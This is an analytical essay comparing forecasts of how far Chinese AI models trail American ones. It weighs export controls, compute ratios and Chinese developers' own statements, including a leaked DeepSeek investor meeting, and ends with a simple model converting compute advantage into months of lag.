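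CNAS's forecast is harder to score because it has no date or size. A reasonable baseline is an estimate by Recorded Future (2025), a security intelligence company, which put Chinese models three to six months behind in May 2025 and judged that the lag was shortening. In 2026, most broad estimates of the lag for open models have been between four and eight months. That could be a small increase, but Recorded Future combined benchmarks with expert opinion, so the two ranges aren't directly comparable.

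More importantly, the CNAS forecast assumed that the controls would hinder China more and more, and this condition was not met for most of the period. The US loosened the controls, first for the H20 and then for the much stronger H200. The results for 2026 therefore neither confirm nor refute the forecast. The November rule brings the condition closer to being met, so models released in 2027 and 2028 would be the fairest test.

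CNAS's forecast relies most heavily on the premise that chips will continue to limit progress. CNAS reports that the compute required for a given capability halves every eight months, but argues that advancing the frontier still takes exponentially more compute. It also warns that the American lead could be short-lived because of smuggling, Chinese investment in chipmaking and the difficulty of supplying power to American data centres.

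### Anthropic's scenarios for 2028

In Anthropic's first scenario, Washington stops Chinese companies from getting smuggled and rented chips, restricts chipmaking tools more tightly and acts against distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, and China doesn't match that year's major advances until 2029 or 2030. In the second scenario, Chinese companies keep their access to American chips and models, and their models are only a few months behind.

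A lead of 12 to 24 months would be large by past standards. Chinese models have lagged by 4 to 14 months on Epoch AI's index since 2023, so only the lower end of Anthropic's range has a precedent. Anthropic writes only that such a lead "may be possible" and gives no probability for either scenario.

The two scenarios differ mainly in what the American government does. Neither covers the outcome a sceptic would most want addressed, in which Washington tightens the controls and Chinese developers stay close anyway, through their own research or through chips made in China. The first scenario depends most on the premise that closing the other routes will work. If Chinese companies' own research explains more of their success than Anthropic thinks, closing those routes will add fewer months to the lead.

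Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends. It sells closed models that compete with cheaper Chinese ones, and it wants the government to help stop rivals from training on its models' outputs, a practice called distillation. Its argument may still be right, but its claims about how much distillation has helped Chinese companies need support from people who don't stand to gain from those policies.

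Both scenarios concern all Chinese models, open or closed. Anthropic believes that Chinese companies are starting to keep their best models closed. If that is right, open models could fall further behind even in the second scenario.

### What forecasting platforms expect

Forecasting platforms have mostly expected the gap to stay small. In October 2025, the 101 participants in Metaculus' *How many months ahead of the rest of the world* (2025) expected the American lead on 1 January 2027 to be 2.4 months on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, 2.9 months on FrontierMath and 3.1 months on a general measure of top capabilities. The FrontierMath forecast looks too low. In July 2026, Kimi K3 scored below an American model that was seven months old, so the forecast would require Chinese developers to make up more than four months in less than half a year.

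Earlier forecasts were mixed. In late November 2024, a little over a month after Xu's forecast, the consensus on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* gave a Chinese model a 24% chance of ranking in the top three on Chatbot Arena within a year, down from about 28% at the end of October. DeepSeek released R1 about two months later. Metaculus forecasters were more optimistic about China. They gave an 81% chance of yes on *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027?*, and the question resolved as yes.

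Another Metaculus question, *How many months after a Western actor trains a 1e26 FLOP model* (2023), is about how long after a Western developer a Chinese one will train a model with 10²⁶ operations. When it closed in January 2025, the median of its 14 forecasters was 11.6 months, and the middle half of the predictions ran from 6.6 to 16.1. That median is longer than most measured lags in capability. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 was trained with about a seventeenth of 10²⁶ operations, yet the model nearly matched GPT-5. A company can evidently be much further behind in training compute than in capability, which weakens the simplest version of the argument that the gap will widen.

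The most relevant forecasts come from Sentinel, a group that estimates the chances of global catastrophes. Sempere (2026) reported in *Sentinel Global Risks Watch* that, in April 2026, the group's average forecast was for an open model to match Claude Mythos Preview on 15 December 2026, about eight months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The forecasters' 90% range ran from May 2026 to May 2028, so it included both an almost immediate match and a lag of more than two years.

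In summer 2026, Sentinel gave a 73% chance that some Chinese model, open or closed, would score at least 160 on Epoch AI's index by March 2027. Claude Fable 5 had reached that score in June, so a Chinese model that met the deadline would lag by at most nine or ten months. Sentinel told a reader that Chinese models would reach 160 if the trend continued, but that a chip shortage could stop it. Both forecasts predate the November rule, which made such a shortage more likely.

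## The case that the gap will stay short or shrink

Forecasters who expect the gap to stay short mostly agree that China has far fewer chips than the United States, and some put the American advantage in compute at five to one or more. They still expect Chinese models to stay within a few months of the frontier, because training one very good model takes only part of a country's compute and new methods spread quickly. Other writers argue that export controls fail or backfire, since a shortage pushes Chinese companies to adapt and to buy Chinese chips. These writers often switch from discussing who has the best model to whose models people use most, though a country can lead in one and trail in the other.

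### A steady lag of three to six months

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects China to trail the United States by three to six months through 2028. The forecast comes from *AI 2027*, the group's scenario of the next few years of AI. Many readers thought the scenario underrated China, and the group responded to them in a follow-up essay.

The group estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024, China 15% and everyone else 10%. It expected these shares to hold through 2027, even allowing for smuggling and growth in China's own production. It also tentatively estimated that compute costs Chinese companies about 60% more than it would without sanctions, and cited reports that they were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies in 2025. If American companies pay the price without sanctions, they were adding about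 6.4 times as much compute as Chinese companies that year (4 × 1.6). That is a little above the existing ratio of five to one, so the group's own figures suggest that the compute gap is growing slowly, though they are too rough to settle the matter.

No single American company controls all of America's chips, so the country's fivefold advantage need not mean a longer lag. The group put Google's share of the world's advanced compute at about 15%, OpenAI's at 5–10% and DeepSeek's at barely 1%. In the scenario, China begins to pool its chips in 2026 and soon has two-thirds of its compute, or 10% of the world's, in one national project. American companies keep their chips separate, and the leader's share grows to 15–20%, only one and a half to two times that of the Chinese project.

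The group also expects ideas to leak. Rivals can learn a lot by using a model, reading papers about it or hiring the people who built it, and in the scenario China also steals methods and finished weights. But the group doesn't expect China to overtake the United States, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. In its model of AI research, a thousandfold increase in talent with no extra compute speeds up progress only 25-fold, so China would gain little even if it had two to four times as much talent as the United States.

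The forecast looks slightly low but reasonable so far, since most broad estimates for 2026 put open models four to eight months behind. But the pooling has hardly begun. In late 2026 Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu each had their own data centres, and Moonshot was renting chips abroad, so something else must have kept the lag short. If that was the spread of methods, the lag could stay short for years, but if it was access to American chips, the November 2026 rule on overseas data centres could lengthen it.

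Competition between American companies offers a little evidence that methods spread from one company to another. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found the top American companies zero to two months apart, whereas the AI 2027 scenario had put the leader three to nine months ahead of its rivals. But those companies are much closer to one another in compute than they are to DeepSeek, so the small gap between them doesn't show that a company with a tenth of the chips could keep up.

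The best reply to the forecast is that the ratio of compute may not stay constant. Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, puts the American advantage at roughly seven to one in November 2026 and writes that it continues to widen. Wang used to think China was better placed in the long run, because it had plenty of electricity and researchers and lacked only chips. He now expects Chinese chips to take at least another decade to approach the leading American ones. The ratios of five and seven come from different estimates, so they don't establish a trend. But if the American share is still 75%, a ratio of seven to one leaves China with about 11% of the world's compute, and a national project with 10% would need nearly every advanced chip in the country.

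The forecast also covers only the years to 2028. If Washington keeps enforcing its export controls poorly, the AI Futures Project expects the American lead to shrink to almost nothing by 2030 and China to make large numbers of its own chips soon afterwards. Strict enforcement that also covered chipmaking equipment and components could delay China's self-sufficiency in chips until the late 2030s. Slower AI progress therefore favours China. By early 2026 progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and after further adjustments the group moved its decisive period from 2027 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

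Electricity could also matter more by then. The group doesn't expect power to hold back American companies before 2029, but China has built far more spare generating capacity. An energy analyst told Fortune that China's reserve margin, its capacity beyond peak demand, has never fallen below 80%.

### Equal models, unequal capacity

In *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (April 2025), Lennart Heim made the bolder prediction that Chinese models would match American ones by the end of that year. Heim led compute research at the think tank RAND, which republished the commentary in May as *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025).

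Heim argues that a country with much less compute can still do a few large training runs, because even US companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models and use the rest for experiments and serving customers. He compares such a country to a manufacturer with few production lines, which can still make an excellent flagship product but can't make many of them or make them cheaply. He puts the US share of compute at 77% and China's at 12%, which implies a ratio of between six and seven to one, although elsewhere in the commentary he says it is roughly ten to one.

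Heim's prediction failed on Epoch AI's index. In December 2025, the Pro version of GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6, and their uncertainty ranges don't overlap. The prediction held up better on other measures. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reports that Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 both scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in January 2026, within weeks of Heim's deadline. Kimi K2.5 cost a quarter as much to use.

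Axios reported that by July 2026 Kimi K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's comparison of text answers. Heim was therefore nearly right about some of the most widely watched scores, but he was wrong judging by private tests, which are stronger evidence.

Heim favoured export controls even though he expected Chinese models to catch up. He thought a chip shortage would limit how many Chinese companies could work at the frontier, how many models they could train at once and how many customers they could serve. He compared AI systems to virtual employees. An economy with ten times the compute can employ roughly ten times as many, even if its best model is no better.

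Heim also expected the controls to have more effect as training runs grew. A Chinese company might need 300,000 Huawei Ascend 910C chips to replace 100,000 Nvidia B200s, and they would use more energy and be harder to coordinate. His forecast of equal models in 2025 is therefore compatible with a wider gap later. He wrote that Chinese parity would be neither permanent nor strategically decisive.

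The weakness in this argument is that it treats the quality of the best model as separate from the total supply of chips. If CNAS and Anthropic are right that more compute also helps a company find better methods, the chips it doesn't use to train its flagship model still help improve the next one. The failed prediction is consistent with this objection, but a single year's results can't prove it.

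### Whether the controls fail or backfire

The simplest argument from critics of the controls is that restricted chips reach China anyway. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that China has received more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips. This helps explain why Chinese models have stayed close to the frontier, but it also suggests that better enforcement could widen the gap. By December 2026, data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips.

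A stronger claim is that Chinese companies have learned to work with fewer good chips. The Asia Society sent several experts to the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Their report, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), describes the shortage as "a managed condition rather than a crisis". Practitioners told Graylin that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the best international ones. Huawei compensates by connecting as many as 8,192 of them to work like one large computer. Graylin judges this an expensive but workable way to train models, and a much less effective way to lower the cost of each answer.

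On this view, tightening the controls further achieves less and less. Engineers who have rewritten their software for Huawei's chips can keep using it even if Washington changes its rules. Triolo reports that Z.ai has already trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Huawei hardware. Graylin concludes that the policy is "working narrowly while losing ground more broadly".

The best reply comes from the same report. In July, Chinese companies still trained their frontier models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they accessed through partners abroad, so much of what looked like adaptation to scarcity was continued access to American chips. Triolo expected Chinese developers to get more advanced Nvidia hardware outside China by the end of 2026, but the November rule has since made that much harder. Adapting also takes time that engineers could otherwise spend improving their models.

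A better test of the claim about adaptation is coming. Triolo expected Moonshot to move smaller jobs to Huawei's chips first and to keep training its flagship models on Nvidia's for as long as it could get thousands of Blackwells. If the November rule cuts off that supply, and Moonshot trains its next flagship on Chinese chips and releases it only a few months behind the frontier, the claim will be much more convincing.

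The boldest claim, whose best-known advocate is Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is that export controls strengthen the Chinese chip industry. Nvidia argues that sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, while bans send their business to Huawei and force Chinese chipmakers to improve. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that Huang repeated the argument to members of Congress on 1 December 2026, but accepted that national security requires some limits.

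Nvidia would profit directly from looser rules. Its CEO, Jensen Huang, once put China's AI market at $50 billion and complained that it was "effectively closed" to American companies. In The Straits Times' *Everything Jensen Huang said about China is out the window* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke writes that no American argued harder for selling AI chips to China. His interest in sales doesn't make him wrong, but his estimates of Chinese progress need checking against other evidence. When Huang said that China was "very, very close", Epoch AI replied that China's top developers still relied mainly on Nvidia chips. If Huawei's chips really were nearly as good, selling Nvidia's to China would do little to keep Chinese developers dependent on them.

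Some critics who don't sell chips reach the same conclusion. Milton Mueller, in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, notes that Beijing launched a $47 billion chip fund in May 2024 and discourages companies from buying Nvidia's products. Many of those companies still prefer American chips, and Mueller argues that Washington helps Beijing reach self-sufficiency by blocking the sales. He compares the controls to the American attempt to restrict cryptography in the 1990s, which businesses and civil society forced the government to abandon. But advanced chips are much harder to copy than encryption software, and China has spent years and many billions trying to reproduce them.

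Mueller's facts also allow the opposite conclusion. If Beijing is determined to build its own chip industry, it will do so whether or not Nvidia sells there, and Nvidia's chips would strengthen Chinese models in the meantime. The claim that controls backfire therefore depends on how much they speed up Chinese chipmaking. That is hard to measure, since Beijing's subsidies and Washington's controls have grown over the same years. Chinese chipmaking has made modest progress so far. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, reports that Huawei's newest chip in 2026 still trailed Nvidia's H100 from 2022. CFR expects Huawei's output to keep falling as a share of Nvidia's.

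Critics and defenders of the controls may also be considering their effects in different decades. The controls could slow the development of Chinese models in 2027 and 2028, when companies can't replace the lost chips, and still leave China with a stronger chip industry in the 2030s. Someone who expects the controls to backfire in the long run could therefore also forecast a wider gap for the next two years.

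### The best model and the most-used model

*Two Loops* argues that chip controls overlook much of China's strength. In the first loop it describes, which is digital, a company publishes a model, developers around the world adapt it, and Chinese companies build on the results and on one another's models. By the end of 2025, developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. DeepSeek used a Qwen model as the base for a small reasoning model that, by its own account, outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini. Sharing models this way means that each company doesn't have to pay for the most expensive stage of training itself.

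In the second loop, a manufacturer adapts a small open model to its production line, the line generates data that nobody could collect from the internet, and engineers use the data to improve the model. Luong gives the example of a factory in Guangdong that uses AI with camera data to inspect its products. Its repair rate fell by 20%, saving about $140,000 a year. These small models can run on modest hardware, so restrictions on the most advanced chips hardly affect them. China's manufacturing base also gives it more places to use them than any other country has.

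Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* similarly says China competes "on a different axis", by spreading cheap models that are close to the frontier. Chan told Congress that China's AI Plus programme aims to bring AI into manufacturing, health care and education, but still judged Chinese models to be several months or more behind.

These are mostly claims about adoption, and they don't imply a shorter lag. China could have the most widely used open models in the world while its best ones fell further behind the frontier. The most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025 was a small one from ByteDance that writes captions for videos. Similarly, data from a production line can make a model better at spotting faulty parts without making it better at mathematics or hacking.

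| Argument | Best model | Adoption and economic use |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | US leads by 3–6 months through 2028 | Not part of the forecast |
| Heim | China matches the US in 2025, perhaps temporarily | US leads because it can run far more AI |
| Luong | US keeps a narrow lead | China gains through open models and its factories |
| Hoover Institution (Wang) | US leads by 6–9 months | China integrates AI better, but American companies earn more |

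Heim expected Chinese models to catch up and American companies to win on deployment, while Luong expects American companies to keep the best models and sees deployment as China's strength. Much of their disagreement is about what useful AI will look like. If most of the value comes from large models that work for hours on hard tasks, companies will need enormous amounts of compute for inference, and the American advantage will grow. If it comes from small models doing narrow tasks, chips will matter much less. Luong cites Nvidia researchers who argue that small models can handle most of the subtasks in AI agents, at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost.

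The usage figures in Luong's own paper show the United States ahead. American models received 93% of visits to the websites of leading chatbots in August 2025. In December ChatGPT had 5.7 billion visits and DeepSeek 451 million. Microsoft estimated that 28.3% of people in the United States used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 16.3% in China, though its data for China were weaker. But website visits don't include use by companies that download a model and run it themselves.

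Adoption could still help Chinese companies improve their best models by bringing in money for chips and researchers, though free downloads may win users without funding the next training run. The sums have been small so far. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue reached about $300 million in June 2026, up from $200 million in April, according to a Bloomberg report cited by NDTV. OpenAI's revenue had reached about $20 billion a year by the end of 2025. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese customers pay little for text models and that most of the growth now comes from abroad.

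The digital loop also depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their weights. Company leaders told Graylin in July that the government had not pressed them to stop. The same month, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Beijing was considering tighter export controls on advanced models. If Beijing adopted those controls, the factory loop could continue in China without the digital loop.

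## What DeepSeek and other Chinese developers say about chips

Forecasts that the gap will widen assume that a chip shortage limits how good a company's models can be. The people who build China's models mostly agree, but several also blame poor data, weak organisation or a reluctance to take risks. The best-known developer is Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek. His hedge fund, High-Flyer, financed the company until it first took money from outside investors in May 2026.

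In a July 2024 interview with a Chinese business publication, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang said that DeepSeek had never been short of money and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He also gave other reasons why Chinese developers were behind. He estimated that the best of them needed four times as much compute as the best foreign developers to get the same result. Their model designs and training methods doubled the requirement, and their less efficient use of data doubled it again. He said the real gap was between originality and imitation, and that Chinese companies had enough capital to innovate but lacked confidence and didn't know how to organise talented people.

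These explanations are compatible with a chip shortage, since a company that wastes compute suffers more from each chip it can't buy. But they imply that Chinese companies could catch up partly through better methods and management, whatever the US government decides about chip exports.

### The leaked investor meeting

In 2026 Liang apparently made a much stronger claim about compute, but the evidence is a leaked transcript. According to OODA Loop's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence*, he was speaking on 20 May to investors in DeepSeek's first outside funding round. The transcript spread on the Chinese internet in July. The fullest text, *梁文锋四小时投资者交流会实录全文* ("complete record of Liang Wenfeng's four-hour investor meeting"), opens with a warning that neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it.

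The meeting almost certainly took place. A month before the leak, GMT Eight's *China's DeepSeek Imposes Anti-Poaching Condition in First External Fundraise* (2026) described a four-hour online meeting between Liang and potential investors in May. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that DeepSeek suspended its second funding round days after the remarks went viral. China Money Network's *DeepSeek Pauses Funding Round After Viral Comments on US-China AI Competition* (2026) attributes the pause to Liang's displeasure at the online reports. That would be a strange reaction if the reports were completely invented, though he could also have been angry about being misquoted.

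In the transcript, Liang says he sets prices so that a server pays for itself in ten months. The newsletter writer Linas points out that this fits the 545% theoretical profit margin DeepSeek published in 2025. The match is weak evidence that the transcript is genuine, because a forger could have looked up the margin. Linas also notes that speech-recognition software garbled the names of some rival models. The points Liang repeats are therefore more reliable than any single word or number.

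He returns several times to the shortage of compute. In the full transcript, he says that DeepSeek's only gap with the United States is in resources, and that differences in talent, models and applications all follow from it. The difference in talent comes partly from the chip shortage, because researchers with less compute run fewer experiments and so learn less.

The shortage also limits the size of DeepSeek's models. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each piece of text, and the compute needed for training depends on the number of these "active" parameters and the amount of training text. Liang puts the largest American models at about 800 billion active parameters and the largest Chinese ones at tens of billions. American companies rarely publish such figures, so the American number is his estimate. He estimates that training a model with 800 billion active parameters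 would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s, with none left over for research. DeepSeek could complete one such training run, but it wouldn't have enough chips for the experiments that should come first.

Liang attributes the shortage both to the difficulty of buying chips and to lower Chinese investment. The 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) that DeepSeek was raising would not pay for a model on the scale of the largest American ones, but he also doubted that he could spend it quickly. He said DeepSeek's purchasing department would have done extremely well if it managed to spend 20 billion yuan in 2026. More money would have helped DeepSeek only if it could also have bought more chips.

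Huawei could not make up the shortfall. It had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950s, which Liang considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips. The 16,000 were 8% of the 200,000 he wanted for a model on the American scale. They were enough to train another model of DeepSeek's current generation but not the next one. The big internet companies were getting perhaps ten times as many. Liang said they also needed Huawei's chips more, because DeepSeek could buy what ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* translates as "noncompliant chips". He was buying from Huawei mainly to help the company improve its software.

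Liang expected the software problems to be over within a year, but he expected Huawei's production to fall short through 2028. He was hopeful about the situation in five years. He said four Ascend 950s do the work of one GB300 and arrive two years later. That two-year gap looks optimistic, since Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

### One-twentieth of American compute

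Zhang Yushuo reported in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* that DeepSeek believed it trailed American leaders by 12 to 18 months and had achieved comparable results with about one-twentieth of their compute. The company aimed to cut the lag to three to six months despite its limited access to chips.

Liang is less precise in the full transcript. In a single answer he puts the lag at 12 months, 12 to 18 months, 6 to 12 months, two years, and one to two years. He calls the one-twentieth figure part of a "narrative" (叙事) about DeepSeek and offers no calculation. He also doesn't say whether he is comparing DeepSeek with one American company or with the whole country, or whether he means all compute or only training compute.

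His account of DeepSeek's own chips doesn't establish the ratio either. He puts the total at the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, while the analyst Dylan Patel guessed in 2024 that DeepSeek had more than 50,000. Most of the 20,000 had arrived in the previous month or two, too late to have trained the models DeepSeek had already released.

The press report also leaves out a condition. Liang's plan for cutting the lag to three to six months calls for "a fraction" of American compute (几分之一, literally one part in several), which would be more than one-twentieth, perhaps several times more. In the transcript, DeepSeek hopes to catch up with the help of many more chips, whereas the press report describes it as relying on efficiency while its chips stay scarce. The shorter lag is therefore weak evidence that Chinese companies can overcome export controls, because Liang seems to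 assume that the shortage will ease.

### What more chips would not fix

Parts of the transcript contradict the claim that compute explains everything. Liang describes data as almost half of a model and says the supply of good labelled data depends on time. He says American companies started earlier, while Chinese ones had been working on it seriously for only about six months. In Momentum Asia's translation, he says money and chips don't limit how fast DeepSeek can expand this work, and he expects China to have handled the problem fairly well within a year.

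He is less consistent about money than about chips. Earlier in the same session, he says DeepSeek can't afford as much expert labelling as American companies, because it costs about as much in China as in the United States. Half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data themselves. Whichever answer is closer to the truth, more chips wouldn't produce the missing data.

Early research may not need many chips either. Liang thinks the next big advance will be continual learning, which would let a model keep learning on the job as a new employee does. Nobody has found a good method yet. He says looking for one takes ideas and very few chips, and compares the search to a lucky dip. If he is right, DeepSeek has a better chance of finding one than its share of the world's compute suggests. It would still need chips to test the method at scale and build it into a product, and a richer rival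 could then copy it faster.

Liang also complains that too many Chinese companies are building general-purpose models. He counts perhaps three in the United States. China has many more, each repeating the others' work with a small share of the country's chips, and he expects only three or four to remain in serious competition. This helps explain how DeepSeek could have a twentieth of an American rival's compute when outside estimates put the United States' overall advantage over China at only five or seven to one. It also means that mergers and closures could give the surviving Chinese companies more compute even if no new chips entered the country.

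Liang also says that DeepSeek lacks neither money nor resources. He is explaining why he worries most about keeping his team together, and he adds that other obstacles would make DeepSeek at most a year or so late. The remark fits his complaints about compute if he means that the shortage delays DeepSeek but doesn't stop it, which a forecaster who expects a longer lag would also predict.

### Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu and ByteDance

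Other Chinese developers had discussed the same problem at a Beijing summit on 10 January 2026. Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said American compute might be 10 to 100 times "ours". The translated transcript in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* doesn't make clear whether he meant China's compute or Alibaba's. Even a tenfold gap would be larger than outside estimates of the gap between the two countries.

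Lin said that OpenAI and other American developers put an enormous amount of compute into research on the next generation of models, while Alibaba used most of its own to meet delivery commitments. Such a shortage would hurt future models more than current ones. It may not be universal, since Liang told investors that demand, rather than compute, would ultimately limit sales to businesses, but DeepSeek doesn't have a large cloud business to supply, as Alibaba does.

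Lin also sees a benefit in scarcity, because it forces engineers to improve algorithms and hardware together. He put the probability that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years at 20%, and called that optimistic. He also described an opportunity that Alibaba missed for reasons unrelated to US policy. In 2021 the company's chip designers asked him what AI models would look like in three years, the time they needed to bring out a chip. He wouldn't commit to an answer, which he now regrets because the basic design of the models hardly changed.

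Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, rated China's chances higher. He named lithography as a main obstacle but considered attitudes more important. He argued that Chinese teams quickly reproduce and improve a method once someone has proved that it works, but that too few people will risk trying an unproven one. Liang said something similar about imitation in 2024, but this view fits less well with the transcript, in which he attributes nearly every difference to compute. A chip shortage could encourage caution, since a failed experiment uses up scarce computing time, but Yao blamed the business environment and culture.

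Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai), also warned the summit about the gap, though translations differ on how strongly. In ChinaTalk's version it "might still be widening", while in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* it "may not have narrowed". His reason was that American models are mostly closed. But anyone who pays for a closed model can test it, so the gap can grow unnoticed only through unreleased models.

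Tang argued that returns from adding compute and data were falling, and that companies should measure how much intelligence they gain per unit of resources. He didn't propose more chips as the solution. Someone with few chips has an incentive to believe this, but if he is right, part of the American advantage will become less and less useful.

Zhang Chi, who spent a year at ByteDance's AI division before moving to Peking University, has described how chips affect the pace of work. In April 2026, he said in Into Asia's *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab* that ByteDance could probably complete one full round of training every six months. He said Google could do it in three, though he described that figure as a rumour. At those speeds, Google could apply the lessons of one model to the next four times a year, compared with twice for ByteDance.

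ByteDance reserved its fastest chips for the teams training its main models, and other teams used H20s. Zhang Chi didn't think any team in a hurry trained on Chinese chips, because they were so hard to use fully. He believed the gap was growing, mainly because of slow iteration, which he said was "definitely tied to chips". But he also blamed poor data, too much reliance on distillation, weaker software infrastructure and a lack of feedback from people doing demanding work.

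He also supported the suspicion that public tests overstate how good Chinese models are. He said that team leaders at ByteDance concentrated on the benchmarks they were responsible for, and that every big Chinese technology company had a model near the frontier, judging by benchmark scores. But when he tried Chinese models on his own work, they were of little use. His evidence is first-hand but narrow, since he worked on mathematics and knew little about ByteDance's total stock of chips.

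### What the speakers stood to gain

Liang was asking for money, so he had good reason to say that his company lacked only resources. But he also told investors that he would struggle to spend their money and that even the full sum wouldn't pay for a model as large as the biggest American ones. These remarks are more credible because they made the investment less attractive. His admission about noncompliant chips is also more credible, because it could cause trouble with the US government. He probably expected it to stay private, as the host had asked the audience not to pass on details such as the number of chips.

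His optimism about Huawei deserves more suspicion because a state-backed AI fund invested in the round and Beijing wants companies to adopt Chinese chips. According to ChinaTalk, training on those chips drew more questions than any other subject, and investors were hard to convince.

Caixin Global (2025) reported that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told programming contestants in November 2025 to expect too much computing power rather than too little. Unless he meant the distant future, this conflicts with Liang's forecast of a shortage through 2028. Ren sells chips and has an interest in making American controls look harmless, while Liang's plans depended on how many chips he could buy.

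The developers who spoke publicly also had reasons to be careful. If a Chinese executive complains that export controls hurt, supporters of the controls can quote him as proof that they work. Tang had just taken his company public, so it was not in his interest to warn about the gap. Zhang Chi guessed that the heads of newly listed companies such as Zhipu would insist they were catching up, but Tang had said nearly the opposite three months earlier. Zhang Chi had left ByteDance and could speak more freely, though he now researches more efficient inference and would like companies to invest in it.

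### What their statements predict

People with quite different interests agree that scarce compute restricts Chinese research, so Chinese companies would probably build better models if they had more chips. But these accounts are a poor guide to how far Chinese models lag. Liang's figures range from six months to two years, while tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, released a month before the meeting, put it two to eight months behind. Two months after the meeting, Kimi K3 came within three points of the leader on one broad index, despite the shortage Liang described.

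Liang may have given longer figures partly because he had unreleased models in mind. An investor asked him about catching up with models that appear in the transcript as "Office" and "MIS". These are probably Anthropic's Opus and Mythos, since the question was about coding and Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview the month before, although Momentum Asia thinks "MIS" refers to DeepSeek's own training software. Liang considered the first a fairly certain target and the second only a goal. If the names do refer to Opus and Mythos, he expected DeepSeek to match the models that customers could already buy but was unsure about the next group.

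He also thought China might match foreign models in 2026, or within a year or two, at the kind of work current models do. The 2026 date looks wrong on the broadest measures, since the best Chinese model trailed by twelve points on Artificial Analysis' index in October. He hoped to begin training a model with about 150 billion active parameters by the end of 2026 or, failing that, in 2027. That would be a big increase for DeepSeek but less than a fifth of his figure for the largest American models.

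Liang made that plan while expecting large deliveries of Nvidia machines within months. DeepSeek builds its own clusters, so the November rule on renting chips abroad may hurt it less than it hurts Moonshot. DeepSeek is more exposed to a crackdown on smuggling and to Nvidia's decision to stop shipping H200s to China.

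## How a compute advantage turns into a lead in months

DeepSeek reportedly believed that it had about one-twentieth of its American rivals' compute and trailed them by 12 to 18 months. A simple model illustrates how such a ratio can turn into a lag, though it leaves out much of what determines a real company's progress.

The model measures progress in effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better methods and data.

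Suppose the compute behind the best models grows g-fold a year and efficiency improves h-fold. The leader's effective compute then grows by a factor of g × h each year. Suppose also that the follower uses the same methods but has only 1/r of the leader's compute. It is then level with the leader of some earlier date, when the leader had r times less effective compute than it has now. The lag is the time the leader has taken to grow r-fold since then:

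lag in years = ln r / (ln g + ln h)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If r is 10, g is 4 and h is 3, the leader's effective compute grows twelvefold a year, so growing tenfold takes 0.93 years, or about 11 months. Each doubling of r adds about 3.3 months. The lag therefore rises much more slowly than the ratio, and even a hundredfold advantage would give a lag of only 22 months.

### Current growth rates

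Newer estimates shorten these lags. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The threefold figure for efficiency comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which estimates a halving time of about eight months, or a 2.8-fold improvement a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also finds about threefold, based on the falling cost of running open models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. But Anson Ho of Epoch AI now thinks tenfold is more likely when all stages of training are counted, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

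With g = 5 and h = 10, a tenfold advantage gives a lag of about 7 months instead of 11, and each doubling adds only 2.1 months. The lag is 12 months at the lower end of Ho's interval for efficiency and 5 months at the upper end.

For a follower, h should be the rate at which the compute needed to match a capability that someone has already reached falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI-risk nonprofit MIRI, estimates this rate separately at 60× per year, which would cut the lag to just under five months. The true rate may be lower, because the estimate relies on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and developers can tune models trained with little compute to public tests.

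### What would make the lag grow

If the ratio of American to Chinese compute stays constant, so does the lag. For example, if both countries' compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold ratio stays tenfold and the lag stays at seven months, even though the difference in the number of chips becomes enormous. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that something like this has happened. It tentatively judges that the overall compute gap between the two countries hasn't changed much, and that this is why the capability gap has stayed similar.

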